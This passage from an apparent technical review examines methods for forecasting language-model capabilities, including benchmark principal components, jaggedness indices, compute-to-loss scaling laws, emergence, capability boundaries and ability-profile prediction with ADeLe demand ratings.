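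Ho and colleagues are cautious about using it that way. They suggest that extrapolating a benchmark's own past scores may work better for forecasting a single benchmark. They also think the model overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most AI models still score near the flat bottom of the S-curve on them. A forecaster who used those estimates would predict progress too late in the areas that are about to improve quickly.

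The shared trend also depends on which benchmarks go into it. For example, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight. Ho and colleagues say their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so the speed-up they found in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, may not extend to other areas.

### What the second component shows

Principal component analysis can show how much is lost by summarizing a model's benchmark scores as one number. The researcher first rescales every benchmark to the same average and spread. The first component is the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all earlier components.

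When two benchmarks' scores have a correlation of *r*, the first principal component is their sum and accounts for (1 + *r*)/2 of the variance. The second is their difference and accounts for the remaining (1 − *r*)/2. If *r* is 0.8, these shares are 90% and 10%. The first component ranks models by overall level, and the second shows which models do better on one benchmark than their overall level would suggest.

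Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and its largest weights were all positive, as expected if the component measures general capability. Epoch filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, which may make the benchmarks look more closely related than they are.

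The second component was only marginally larger than random data would produce. It gives positive weight to computer use and simulated office work, and negative weight to video questions, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. Five Claude models scored highest on it and five OpenAI models lowest, so Epoch named it "Claudiness". It looks more like a division between companies' priorities than between kinds of ability, such as language and vision.

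Epoch describes two possible worlds that would produce almost the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, performance on unrelated tasks depends on one ability, so improving it raises all the scores. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want models that do everything and developers pay for each improvement. Epoch takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since heavy investment in coding agents did not make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics. If investment shifted away from an area, its scores would keep rising in the deep world but stall in the contingent one. Experiments that train a model in one area and test it in another can distinguish the two worlds more directly than any table of scores.

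Later results suggest that a developer's strengths and weaknesses can change, so a forecast that treats them as permanent may be wrong. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude were better at software and worse at mathematics than their general ECI implied. But in mathematics, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 came within one point of their general level, a smaller gap than for earlier models.

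These comparisons use separate indices for mathematics and software, which show which models are strong in an area for their general level but not which area is improving fastest. A mathematics ECI of 160 means that a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns that the method rescales every area to the general index. If all models suddenly improved twice as fast in mathematics, the rescaling would hide it.

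The general ECI can also cover little of an area. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, many of which the general ECI does not include, and concluded that Claude Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Someone who followed only the general ECI could have missed much of that advance.

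### Predicting one task from others

Earlier researchers had used the overlap between tasks to make predictions. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023), Ye and colleagues studied BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. They trained a small neural network to predict a model's score from its family, its size, the task and the number of examples in the prompt. It predicted withheld results with an R² above 95%. But they had withheld the results at random, so the network had usually seen other models' results on the same task and the same model's results on other tasks. Filling in these missing results is much easier than forecasting how models that do not exist yet will perform.

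In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto introduced observational scaling laws. They reduced each model's benchmark scores to a few principal components and found that, within a family of models, these components rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. They then used the components to predict performance on other tasks. This approach lets researchers study scaling with models that other people have already trained, which saves a lot of money.

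In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the first component in this method is largely a stand-in for model size. Large models outscore small ones on nearly everything, so any technique for finding the biggest difference between models will find size. Kearns proposed a statistical model in which size influences several separate capabilities, which in turn produce the scores, with some measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard of open models, this statistical model predicted withheld tasks more accurately than the observational scaling laws did.

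If Kearns is right, different areas improve together largely because they all respond to scale. That pattern would then be a poor guide to what happens when developers improve models in other ways, such as reinforcement learning on mathematics and code.

Researchers also disagree about how many distinct abilities models have. The *ADELE technical blog*, from a project that profiles models on separate abilities, contrasts a 2023 study that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another that found one. It argues that the number of factors means little unless the tests cover most kinds of ability.

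### Have reasoning models pulled the areas apart?

If newer training methods improve some areas more than others, the first component should account for less of the variance among recent models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tests this by analysing four periods separately. The four benchmarks cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming.

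| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The first component's share of the variance fell when reasoning models arrived, and a second component seemed to separate long searches for an answer from broad recall. But the last row has only four models, which Krakauer accepts is too few to confirm a second factor. Four models can differ along at most three components, so the first would account for at least a third of the variance even if the benchmarks were unrelated. The benchmarks were also old by late 2024. When the best models all score near the maximum, the remaining differences are partly noise, which lowers the correlations even if the models haven't specialised.

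The table is a reason to repeat the analysis with harder benchmarks and more models, but it is not enough on its own to abandon the shared trend.

### Putting a number on jaggedness

Some researchers would rather measure unevenness directly. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose an index that compares models with people. For each task, they convert the model's score *x* to

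*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *s*

where *μ* is the average human score and *s* is the standard deviation of human scores. They limit *z* to a range such as −3 to 3, so that one superhuman result cannot dominate. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of *z* across tasks. It is zero when a model is equally far above or below people on everything.

Morris and colleagues give an example with two tasks, the AIME mathematics contest and a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it on the puzzles, so *J* was 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 above the human average in mathematics and 0.47 above it on the puzzles, so *J* fell to 0.91. They describe the newer model as smoother.

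Much of the apparent smoothing comes from the ceiling of the mathematics contest, since the older model already answered an average of 13.2 of its 15 questions. The puzzle score improved about five times as much as the mathematics score when measured in human standard deviations, but only about 1.5 times as much in log-odds (1.46 versus 0.95). The example is meant to illustrate the method, not to report a finding about Gemini, but any profile that includes nearly saturated tests would have the same problem.

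A high *J* does not refute the one-factor model either. People and neural networks find different things hard, so a network with a single underlying capability could still look very jagged compared with a person. Changes in *J* are more useful to a forecaster, as long as no test is close to its limit.

### One curve or two?

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* claimed that every capability the company can measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, "has so far followed the same curve". Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, replied that tasks without checkable answers follow a lower curve. If Anthropic is right, progress in mathematics and programming is a fair guide to progress in areas such as judgement and taste, but if Ord is right, forecasts based on the usual benchmarks will be too optimistic about those areas.

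Anthropic's evidence comes from its own staff's work. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another test, Claude models proposed the next step in 129 real research sessions, each at a point where the researcher had taken a wrong turn. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

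The first measure gained 2.2 in log-odds over six months and the second gained 0.5 over five, so the first rose more than three times as fast. One is a success rate and the other is a rate of beating a human choice, and the one-factor model allows for such differences through its slopes. Still, these figures support at most the conclusion that both abilities are improving and neither has levelled off, and they don't establish a common rate.

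They are also a weak test of Ord's claim. Claude judged the results in both cases, and it may share the blind spots of the models it was judging. Open-ended tasks can also have checkable answers. In one of Anthropic's examples, an engineer gave Claude a vague description of crashing training jobs, and Claude found the setting responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. Anyone could check the fix by seeing whether the jobs still crashed.

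In an earlier essay, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord explained why he expects a difference. During pretraining, a model learns something from every token (a word or part of a word). Ord estimates that it gains about three bits of information per token for most of the training. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail check, the model may write 10,000 tokens, or over a million on a long task, and then receive at most one bit. He estimates that this provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining does.

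Reinforcement learning has still produced large gains, and Ord argues that it does so by teaching narrow skills in depth. Pretraining covered thousands of subjects that nobody had specifically targeted, so a better score in one area usually came with improvements elsewhere. He expects this to happen less as reinforcement learning makes up more of training. He cites DeepMind's game-playing systems, where training on one Atari game usually interfered with learning another, and a system that was superhuman at Go could not play noughts and crosses against a child.

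Ord presents this as a hypothesis and notes that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, so it may learn less. Partial credit for unfinished work could supply more than one bit. The game examples are the weakest part of the argument, because those systems started with no general knowledge. A language model starts reinforcement learning with broad knowledge from pretraining, and a little feedback may be enough to improve how it uses that knowledge in many areas.

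"A lower curve" could also mean two things, which an extra term in the one-factor model separates:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α*(*C* − *D* − *kt*)

Here *t* is the number of years since reasoning models arrived, and *k* is how much further an area falls behind the common trend each year. If *k* is zero, the area may be hard and its scores low, but it improves as fast as the trend, and the difficulty *D* accounts for the constant lag. If *k* is 0.2 and general capability grows by 0.55 a year, the area advances by only 0.35 a year and the gap keeps widening. Only a positive *k* would contradict Anthropic's claim in a way that matters for long forecasts.

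To estimate *k*, researchers would need tasks without checkable answers that models had attempted in the same form before and after September 2024. Developers must not have been able to train on these tasks, and human experts should grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. As a related test, Epoch AI has suggested finding an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and checking whether scores on it rise with general capability. But outsiders do not know what the models were trained on, so they cannot be sure what counts as unusual.

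The comparison also needs checkable tasks that developers have ignored. The closest existing example is WeirdML, the only measure that did not speed up in Epoch's study of acceleration. If such tasks lag as much as the uncheckable ones, the cause is where developers direct their training, and an area could catch up as soon as they start training for it. If only the uncheckable tasks lag, the problem is the feedback itself, and more investment alone is less likely to close the gap.

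## Predicting single tasks from training compute

Extrapolating a trend over calendar time means assuming that developers will keep adding resources at about the past rate. A developer deciding whether to pay for a large training run instead needs to forecast what that particular run will achieve. Developers usually do this by training small models and extrapolating the results to larger amounts of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

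The method uses training compute to predict a network's loss, which is its average prediction error, and then uses the loss to predict the network's score on a task.

### From compute to loss

A language model's loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If it always gives the right token a probability of one half, its loss is 0.69. If it gives the right token a quarter, its loss is 1.39. As compute *C* grows, the loss falls along a power law plus a constant:

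*L*(*C*) = *L*∞ + (*C*₀ / *C*)^*α*

The constant *L*∞ is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model becomes, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The second term is the reducible loss, and its exponent *α* determines how fast it shrinks as compute grows. Ten times the compute leaves 89% of the reducible loss when *α* is 0.05 and 68% when *α* is 0.17.

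Early studies found different exponents for different kinds of data. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu varied the amount of training data in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI varied compute in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020).

| Kind of data | Exponent in training data (Hestness and colleagues) | Exponent in compute (Henighan and colleagues) |
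|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.066 to 0.095 | 0.048 |
| Translation | 0.128 | |
| Speech | 0.299 | |
| Images | 0.309 to 0.488 (classifying) | 0.10 to 0.19 (generating) |
| Video | | 0.14 |
| Mathematics problems | | 0.17 |

At these exponents, and ignoring any floor, halving the errors of an image classifier takes about 9 times as much data, while halving the loss in word prediction takes about 39,000 times as much. Hestness and colleagues also found that better network designs lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. The exponent therefore seemed to be a fixed property of the data, and comparing exponents seemed to be a way to predict which areas would improve fastest.

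That ranking was less reliable than it seemed. The text exponent of 0.048 comes from a fit without *L*∞, the floor on the loss, because even the largest language models of the time gave no usable estimate of it. Leaving out the floor makes the exponent too small. For example, with a floor of 1 and a true exponent of 0.1, a loss of 2 falls to 1.79 after a tenfold increase in compute. A fit without the floor would give an exponent of 0.047. Exponents also vary within one kind of data. The exponent for photographs was 0.19 at 8 by 8 pixels and 0.10 at 32 by 32. The classifiers' exponent was 0.309 when only the first guess counted and 0.488 when any of the top five did.

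The ranking failed as a forecast. Text came last in both studies, but language models made the most dramatic progress in the following years. An exponent gives the gain from each tenfold increase in resources, but not how many such increases an area will receive or how much a given drop in loss improves performance on the tasks people care about.

### Do the exponents really differ?

Researchers disagree about whether the exponent depends on the data. The more common explanation of the power law is that networks learn frequent patterns before rare ones, which would tie the exponent to the data. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue instead that the training procedure and the network's design determine the exponent. They divide the reducible loss into three parts, one inversely proportional to the network's width, one to its depth, and one to the cube root of training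 time. With the best balance of model size and data, these parts together give an exponent of 1/6 in compute. Ten times the compute would then remove 32% of the reducible loss in every area, and the kind of data would affect only the starting level and the floor.

Liu and Gore's formula fits the losses of three families of language models well, but that is weak evidence for a claim about every kind of data. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) gives evidence against that claim. It predicts the exponent in training data from two statistics of the text. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, it gets 0.14, which matches the measured losses, whereas Liu and Gore expect about 0.33.

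Results from programming don't settle the question either. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models on code and found an exponent of 0.30 for training data, close to a third, but 0.49 for model size. The loss on code kept falling steeply at sizes where the loss on ordinary language had begun to flatten. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Scaling Laws for Code*, compared seven programming languages and found the highest exponents for Python and notably smaller ones for Rust. They think Rust's strict rules make it learnable with less data and smaller models. If so, a small exponent can mean that an area is easy and almost fully learned, while a forecaster would conclude the opposite from the ranking.

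The loss itself is predictable over short extrapolations. Luo and colleagues tested their better formula on three larger training runs, and its errors were between 0.1% and 1%. The formula's long-run predictions are much less certain. A simpler formula fitted the original runs nearly as well, with an average error of 1.0% against 0.8%, but it predicts that the loss will level off at 0.22, while the better formula predicts that it will approach zero.

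### From loss to a task score

The second step needs a curve that turns loss into a score. A simple choice is to let the log-odds of success rise in a straight line as the loss falls. Over a modest range of compute, the two steps then reduce to:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* · log₁₀(*C*)

Here *b* is the gain in log-odds from ten times the compute. The table follows two invented tasks that both start at 20%.

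| Compute | Task with *b* = 1.5 | Task with *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 20% | 20% |
| 10 times | 53% | 29% |
| 100 times | 83% | 40% |

Reaching 50% takes about 8 times today's compute on the first task and about 590 times on the second. Today's scores are identical, so we can't predict this difference from them. Estimating *b* requires results from models trained with different amounts of compute.

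The last row is probably too optimistic. If the log-odds follow the loss and the loss follows a power law, each tenfold increase in compute adds less to the log-odds than the one before. With the exponent of 1/6 that Liu and Gore propose, the second increase adds 68% as much as the first, and the faster task reaches 76% instead of 83%. The order of the two tasks stays the same.

### Twenty correct steps

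Some tasks do not seem to follow such a curve, because models score near zero over a wide range of sizes and then improve abruptly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and conclude that nobody can predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. The examples in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) include multi-step reasoning and some specialised coding tasks.

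Simple arithmetic can produce jumps like these. Suppose a task requires several steps, each step succeeds or fails independently, and one mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is then the accuracy per step raised to the number of steps.

| Accuracy per step | Success on 5 steps | Success on 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
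| 99% | 95% | 82% |

As a model's accuracy per step rises from 70% to 80%, its score on a benchmark of a hundred 20-step tasks stays near zero. The score later jumps from 12% to 82% as accuracy per step rises from 90% to 99%. Someone who had tracked accuracy per step would have seen steady improvement throughout and could have predicted the jump. This calculation assumes that the model never notices a mistake. A model that checks its work can succeed at lower accuracy per step.

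In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo extended this reasoning into a general objection to emergence. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they argued that many reported jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. When they replotted results with continuous measures, most curves became smooth, though they accepted that some real jumps might exist.

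*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) tested models at intermediate points of training on MMLU and C-Eval, multiple-choice tests of knowledge in English and Chinese respectively. It scored the answers by accuracy, by the probability the model gave to the right option, and by the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. The last two measures are continuous, so they should improve smoothly if sudden jumps are only an artifact of discontinuous measures like accuracy. But all three stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level, and then improved.

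*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examined the role of chance by training networks on addition from different random starting values and testing them on lengths not seen in training. Their results fell into separate clusters, even on a continuous measure of error. An apparent jump between two model sizes can therefore be partly luck, since a researcher who trains only one network of each size may get a smaller one that happens to fail and a larger one that happens to succeed. In such cases, it makes sense to forecast the probability that a training run will produce the skill.

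All-or-nothing scoring explains some jumps but not all of them. It is also often the right way to score, because a program with one wrong line may be useless. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that the choice of measure depends partly on what counts as mastering a task. A continuous measure helps forecasters when small models already make progress on it. If it also stays flat up to a threshold, forecasters cannot tell from the small models where the threshold is. Once a few models have crossed it, however, forecasters can use the result of Du and colleagues to look up the loss at which the skill appeared and estimate how much compute a similar model needs to reach that loss.

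### How often the second step fails

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly enough to fit a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the rest, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, showed no trend, were too noisy to interpret, or jumped suddenly.

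The 39% figure is somewhat harsh because the test counts tasks that follow an S-curve as failures, even though the one-factor model in the previous section predicts S-curves. But a forecaster who has data only from the flat lower end of an S-curve can't work out where it will turn upwards, so counting these tasks as failures is fair when the aim is to predict new abilities.

The pattern for a single task can also depend on details of the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and found that results for three of them differed between the studies. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, improved steadily in one study but went up and down in the other, which offered fewer answer choices. Performance on BoolQ, a reading test, showed no trend in one study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of loss.

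The text used to measure loss can also change which models seem better at a task. On CoQA, a test of questions asked in conversation, models trained on one collection of web text seemed better than models trained on another when researchers measured loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on program code. A forecaster comparing two developers' models could therefore reach either conclusion, depending on which text they chose.

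Some of the irregularity comes from small models trained with poorly chosen settings. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (*Small-Scale Experiments*, 2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. Models this small are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. When 4 settings were tried at each size, no scaling law was visible, and an accurate one appeared only with 256. Larger models were less sensitive. But careful tuning mainly improves the first step of the method, the prediction of loss. For the second step, predicting ability from loss, the paper relies on an earlier finding that models with equal loss have equal abilities if they learned from the same data. A developer can train a series of test models on the same data, but people forecasting capability areas usually have to compare models from several companies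 over several years and can't hold the data fixed.

### Weighting the tokens that matter

The relationship between compute and scores also depends on the training data. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, trained two series of models that had the same design and drew on the same sources of text, but in different proportions. At equal compute, the two series scored differently on tests of common sense and reasoning.

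Ge and colleagues blame the averaging. The loss gives every token equal importance, but predicting a comma requires much less than predicting the result of a calculation. Two models can therefore have the same average loss and quite different strengths. Observational scaling laws avoid this problem by replacing loss with components of benchmark scores. Ge and colleagues keep the loss but give each token *i* its own weight *w*:

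capability score = −(1/*N*) · sum of *w*ᵢ · ln(*p*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of characters in the test text and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token. An S-curve that starts at the level of random guessing then converts the capability score into a benchmark score.

A small language model with an added scoring layer produces the weights. Training alternates between fitting the S-curve to known benchmark scores with the weights fixed, and then changing the weights to reduce the remaining errors. In a puzzle about people swapping coloured balls, the words with the largest weights were those that a reader could predict only by working through the swaps.

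The researchers learned the weights from small models and tested the predictions on larger ones, such as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. The table converts their mean squared errors into typical errors in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Plain average loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 15 | 4 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 24 | 5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27 | 8 |
| C-Eval (knowledge, in Chinese) | 16 | 6 |
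| CMMLU (knowledge, in Chinese) | 16 | 6 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 6 | 7 |

The improvement was large on every benchmark except HellaSwag, where the plain average was slightly better. Measuring the loss only on the correct answers to each benchmark's own questions, a more obvious fix, did worse than the plain average on all six benchmarks.

This method works well for predicting how larger models will do on a benchmark that smaller ones can already partly solve. It is less useful for predicting which area will next start improving rapidly, because the weights are learned from differences between existing models' scores and can't be learned if every model scores zero. All six benchmarks have objectively correct answers, so the method is untested on areas such as taste or judgement.

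### What the best models reach at a given compute

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, study finished models without using the loss. They collected results for about 7,000 versions of language models, more than 2,000 of which they tested themselves. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated a capability boundary, which is the score that the best models built with a given amount of pretraining compute reach.

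"Best" here means the 98th percentile, so about one model in fifty should score above the boundary. Zhang and colleagues avoided the maximum because a single outlier could determine it. For example, one model built on Meta's smallest Llama 3.2 scored 83% on BBH, while the next best with the same base scored 36%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that such outliers can come from leaked or memorised test questions.

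The boundary is an S-curve in the logarithm of compute. The fitting procedure sets its height by penalising errors unevenly. A model *r* points above the curve adds 0.98*r* to the total penalty, while one *r* points below adds only 0.02*r*, so the fitted curve has few models above it.

The researchers divided the models on a public leaderboard into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025, fitted the curve to each period and tested it on the next. Their main measure, the coverage error, is the share of new models that score at or below the old curve, minus 98%. A negative error means that more than the expected 2% of new models scored above the curve.

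| Benchmark | Boundary at 10²⁴ operations | Did the old curve fit newer models? |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 70.0% | Yes |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.4% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge questions) | 56.3% | Yes |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 53.5% | Yes |
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 82.8% | Less well, mainly in the first test |
| MATH Level 5 (hard contest problems) | 53.9% | No, newer models exceeded it |

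On the first four benchmarks, the coverage error stayed within 2%. This is less precise than it sounds, because a curve that was much too high would have no models above it and its coverage error would still be only +2%. The uneven penalty does detect curves that are too high, and it also remained stable on these four benchmarks, which makes the result more convincing. Compute clearly adds information, but less than one might conclude from the 2% figure. Across all six benchmarks, the average coverage error was 2.2%, compared with 3.6% for a flat line that ignored compute, and the average penalty was about a fifth lower.

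A later check extended the test by a year. On about 2,400 further models released between April 2024 and March 2026, the old boundaries still held on every task except MATH Level 5. On that task, the best scores at a given level of compute kept rising, mostly among models with large compute budgets and hardly at all among models with small budgets.

### Which areas compute can forecast

Compute forecasts scores better on benchmarks where models gain little after pretraining. Whether a benchmark tests knowledge or reasoning is a worse guide, since BBH and MuSR test reasoning and their boundaries barely moved. Models straight out of pretraining already score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, where later training, including reinforcement learning, makes up much of the difference. Later training helps most on these two benchmarks, and the old curves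 also fitted them worst. The compute figure covers only pretraining, so it misses any improvement in later training methods.

The contrast is similar when model size is held fixed. Between the earliest and latest models in the data, the estimated boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, gains of 6.2 and 1.8 in log-odds. Some of the rise on both tests may come from longer training, since models of the same size can be trained with different amounts of compute. Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter per token, so a model of this size uses about 1.6 × 10²³ operations on 2 trillion tokens and ten times as many on 20 trillion.

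Leaked test questions could also explain part of the rise in mathematics scores. Zhang and colleagues checked 90 models to see whether those released after the 2025 AIME contest did better on it than their scores on MATH-500, an older set of problems, would predict. They found a small advantage that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.15). The check cannot detect leaks of the MATH-500 problems, because those were public before any of the models came out.

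The tests also covered only levels of compute that both the older and the newer models had reached. Within that range, they show that a boundary lasts from one generation of models to the next. Forecasting the frontier requires extending the curve to a training run ten times larger than any before it, and the tests did not check whether that works.

Within those limits, compute predicts scores best in areas where training methods have changed little, and it underestimates scores where methods are improving quickly. This makes it hard to pick the fastest area from compute alone, since mathematics rose fastest and was also the area that the compute curve missed. But the misses can help detect other causes of improvement. Of 500 new models, about 10 should score above the old boundary, so if 40 do, something other than pretraining compute is probably raising scores in that area. This check is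 also fairly cheap, since Zhang and colleagues recovered nearly the same boundaries at about a fifth of the testing cost. It can reveal a break from the trend only after the first models have broken from it, so predicting a break requires information about the tasks and the training methods.

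## Predicting success from ability profiles

Forecasts based on training compute treat a benchmark as a single score and ignore what its questions require. A more detailed approach is to rate each question on the abilities it requires, measure a model's level on the same abilities, and compare the two. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried this with 15 language models and 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. Nature published the study in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

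### Rating what each question demands

Each question gets a rating on 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and understanding what other people believe or want. Five cover branches of knowledge. The last two measure what can make a question harder without requiring more ability: how unusual it is, since a model may have memorised a common question, and how long it takes, since a model is more likely to make a mistake in ten easy additions than in one. A nineteenth number gives the chance of getting the question wrong by guessing, which is 75% with four options.

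The scales run from 0 to 5, and the top level also includes anything harder. A written rubric describes each level and gives three sample questions. In a well-known puzzle about false beliefs, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is out of the room, and the question is where Sally will look for it. The puzzle may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues intended the levels to be comparable across scales. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(*l* − 1) can answer a question at level *l*, which is one in a hundred at level 3 and one in ten thousand at level 5. In principle, forecasters can use the levels to compare a year's progress in mathematics with a year's progress in social reasoning, but only roughly. The rule comes from education statistics and the researchers' judgement, not from giving the questions to large samples of people.

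OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the questions. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated 50 questions per scale and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

A benchmark's label can be a poor guide to what it measures. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also rated considerably on most of the other scales. One question about a 58-year-old man, from a benchmark whose name suggests calculation, rated only 2 for quantitative reasoning but 5 for applied sciences, which include medicine. If scores on such questions rise, better medical knowledge may be the reason.

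### From results to an ability level

To measure a model's abilities, the researchers run it on all the questions and then take one scale at a time. At each level of that scale, they keep only the questions that are rated no higher on any other scale. The question about the 58-year-old man therefore counts towards the curve for applied sciences but not the one for quantitative reasoning, because a model might fail it for reasons unrelated to numbers. They then fit the S-curve from the first section, with the demand level as the difficulty. The model's ability on that scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. The 18 abilities make up its ability profile.

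A model's ability does not change when a new model comes out, because the difficulty of the questions comes from the rubrics. In factor analysis, by contrast, a model's position depends on which other models are in the data. Ability also stays the same when the mix of questions changes. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of the questions behind its natural science curve correctly, and its ability was 4.3. Repeating the 699 hardest of those questions 500 times would lower its average to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. Adding harder questions would therefore distort a trend in percentages but not a trend in abilities.

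Zhou and colleagues give an invented example with four abilities. The model's levels are (1, 2, 4, 2) and the question's demands are (0, 4, 1, 0). The question doesn't require the first or fourth ability, and the model has more than enough of the third. Its second ability is two levels short, so the model is predicted to fail. Improving any of the other three abilities would make no difference, but raising the second to 4 would give the model about an even chance of success.

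"Failure" here means a low chance of success, and how low depends on the slope. With a shortfall of two levels, the chance is 5% if the slope is 1.5 and 27% if it is 0.5. In the real data, the curves were steep for attention and much flatter for knowledge of social science. The explanation also assumes that one ability can't make up for another, which is not always true. For example, people can recognise a friend by voice when it is too dark to see the friend's face.

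### How well the predictions held up

For the actual predictions, the researchers avoided that assumption by training a random forest for each model. A random forest is a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. Each forest learns from its model's results on other questions, then uses a new question's 19 numbers to estimate the model's chance of answering correctly.

They compared it with two other methods that work from the question's text. One is also a random forest, but its input is the average of the question's word vectors (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words). The other is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which they trained further to predict success directly from the text.

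The main measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the classifier gave a higher estimate to a random question the model got right than to a random question the model got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect classifier gives 1. Using the model's average score as the estimate for every question also gives 0.5, because no question then ranks above another. The averages in the table give more weight to the stronger models.

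| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word vectors | Further-trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, the predictor based on demand ratings was no better than the Llama predictor at telling successes from failures, although it trained in 4 seconds per model instead of 300 hours on a graphics processor. It did better on new benchmarks. There, the word-vector predictor scored 0.40 for GPT-4o, which is worse than guessing, because the patterns it had learned from earlier benchmarks led to wrong predictions. The demand ratings also gave more accurate probabilities. On new benchmarks, their predicted success rates were typically off by about 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the Llama predictor.

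The middle row is an easier test than it sounds, because a withheld task can come from a benchmark whose other tasks were available for training. For example, physics questions might be withheld while chemistry questions in the same format are not. The last row is closer to what a forecaster faces.

The method did worst when predicting how reasoning models would perform on new benchmarks. From familiar tasks to new benchmarks, the AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of this drop to a shortage of very hard questions. The o1 model answered 84% of the questions correctly, and the best models still succeeded fairly often at level 5, so there were few failures to learn from. Later models would make this problem worse unless the questions also became harder. They propose a second set of rubrics for levels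 5 to 10.

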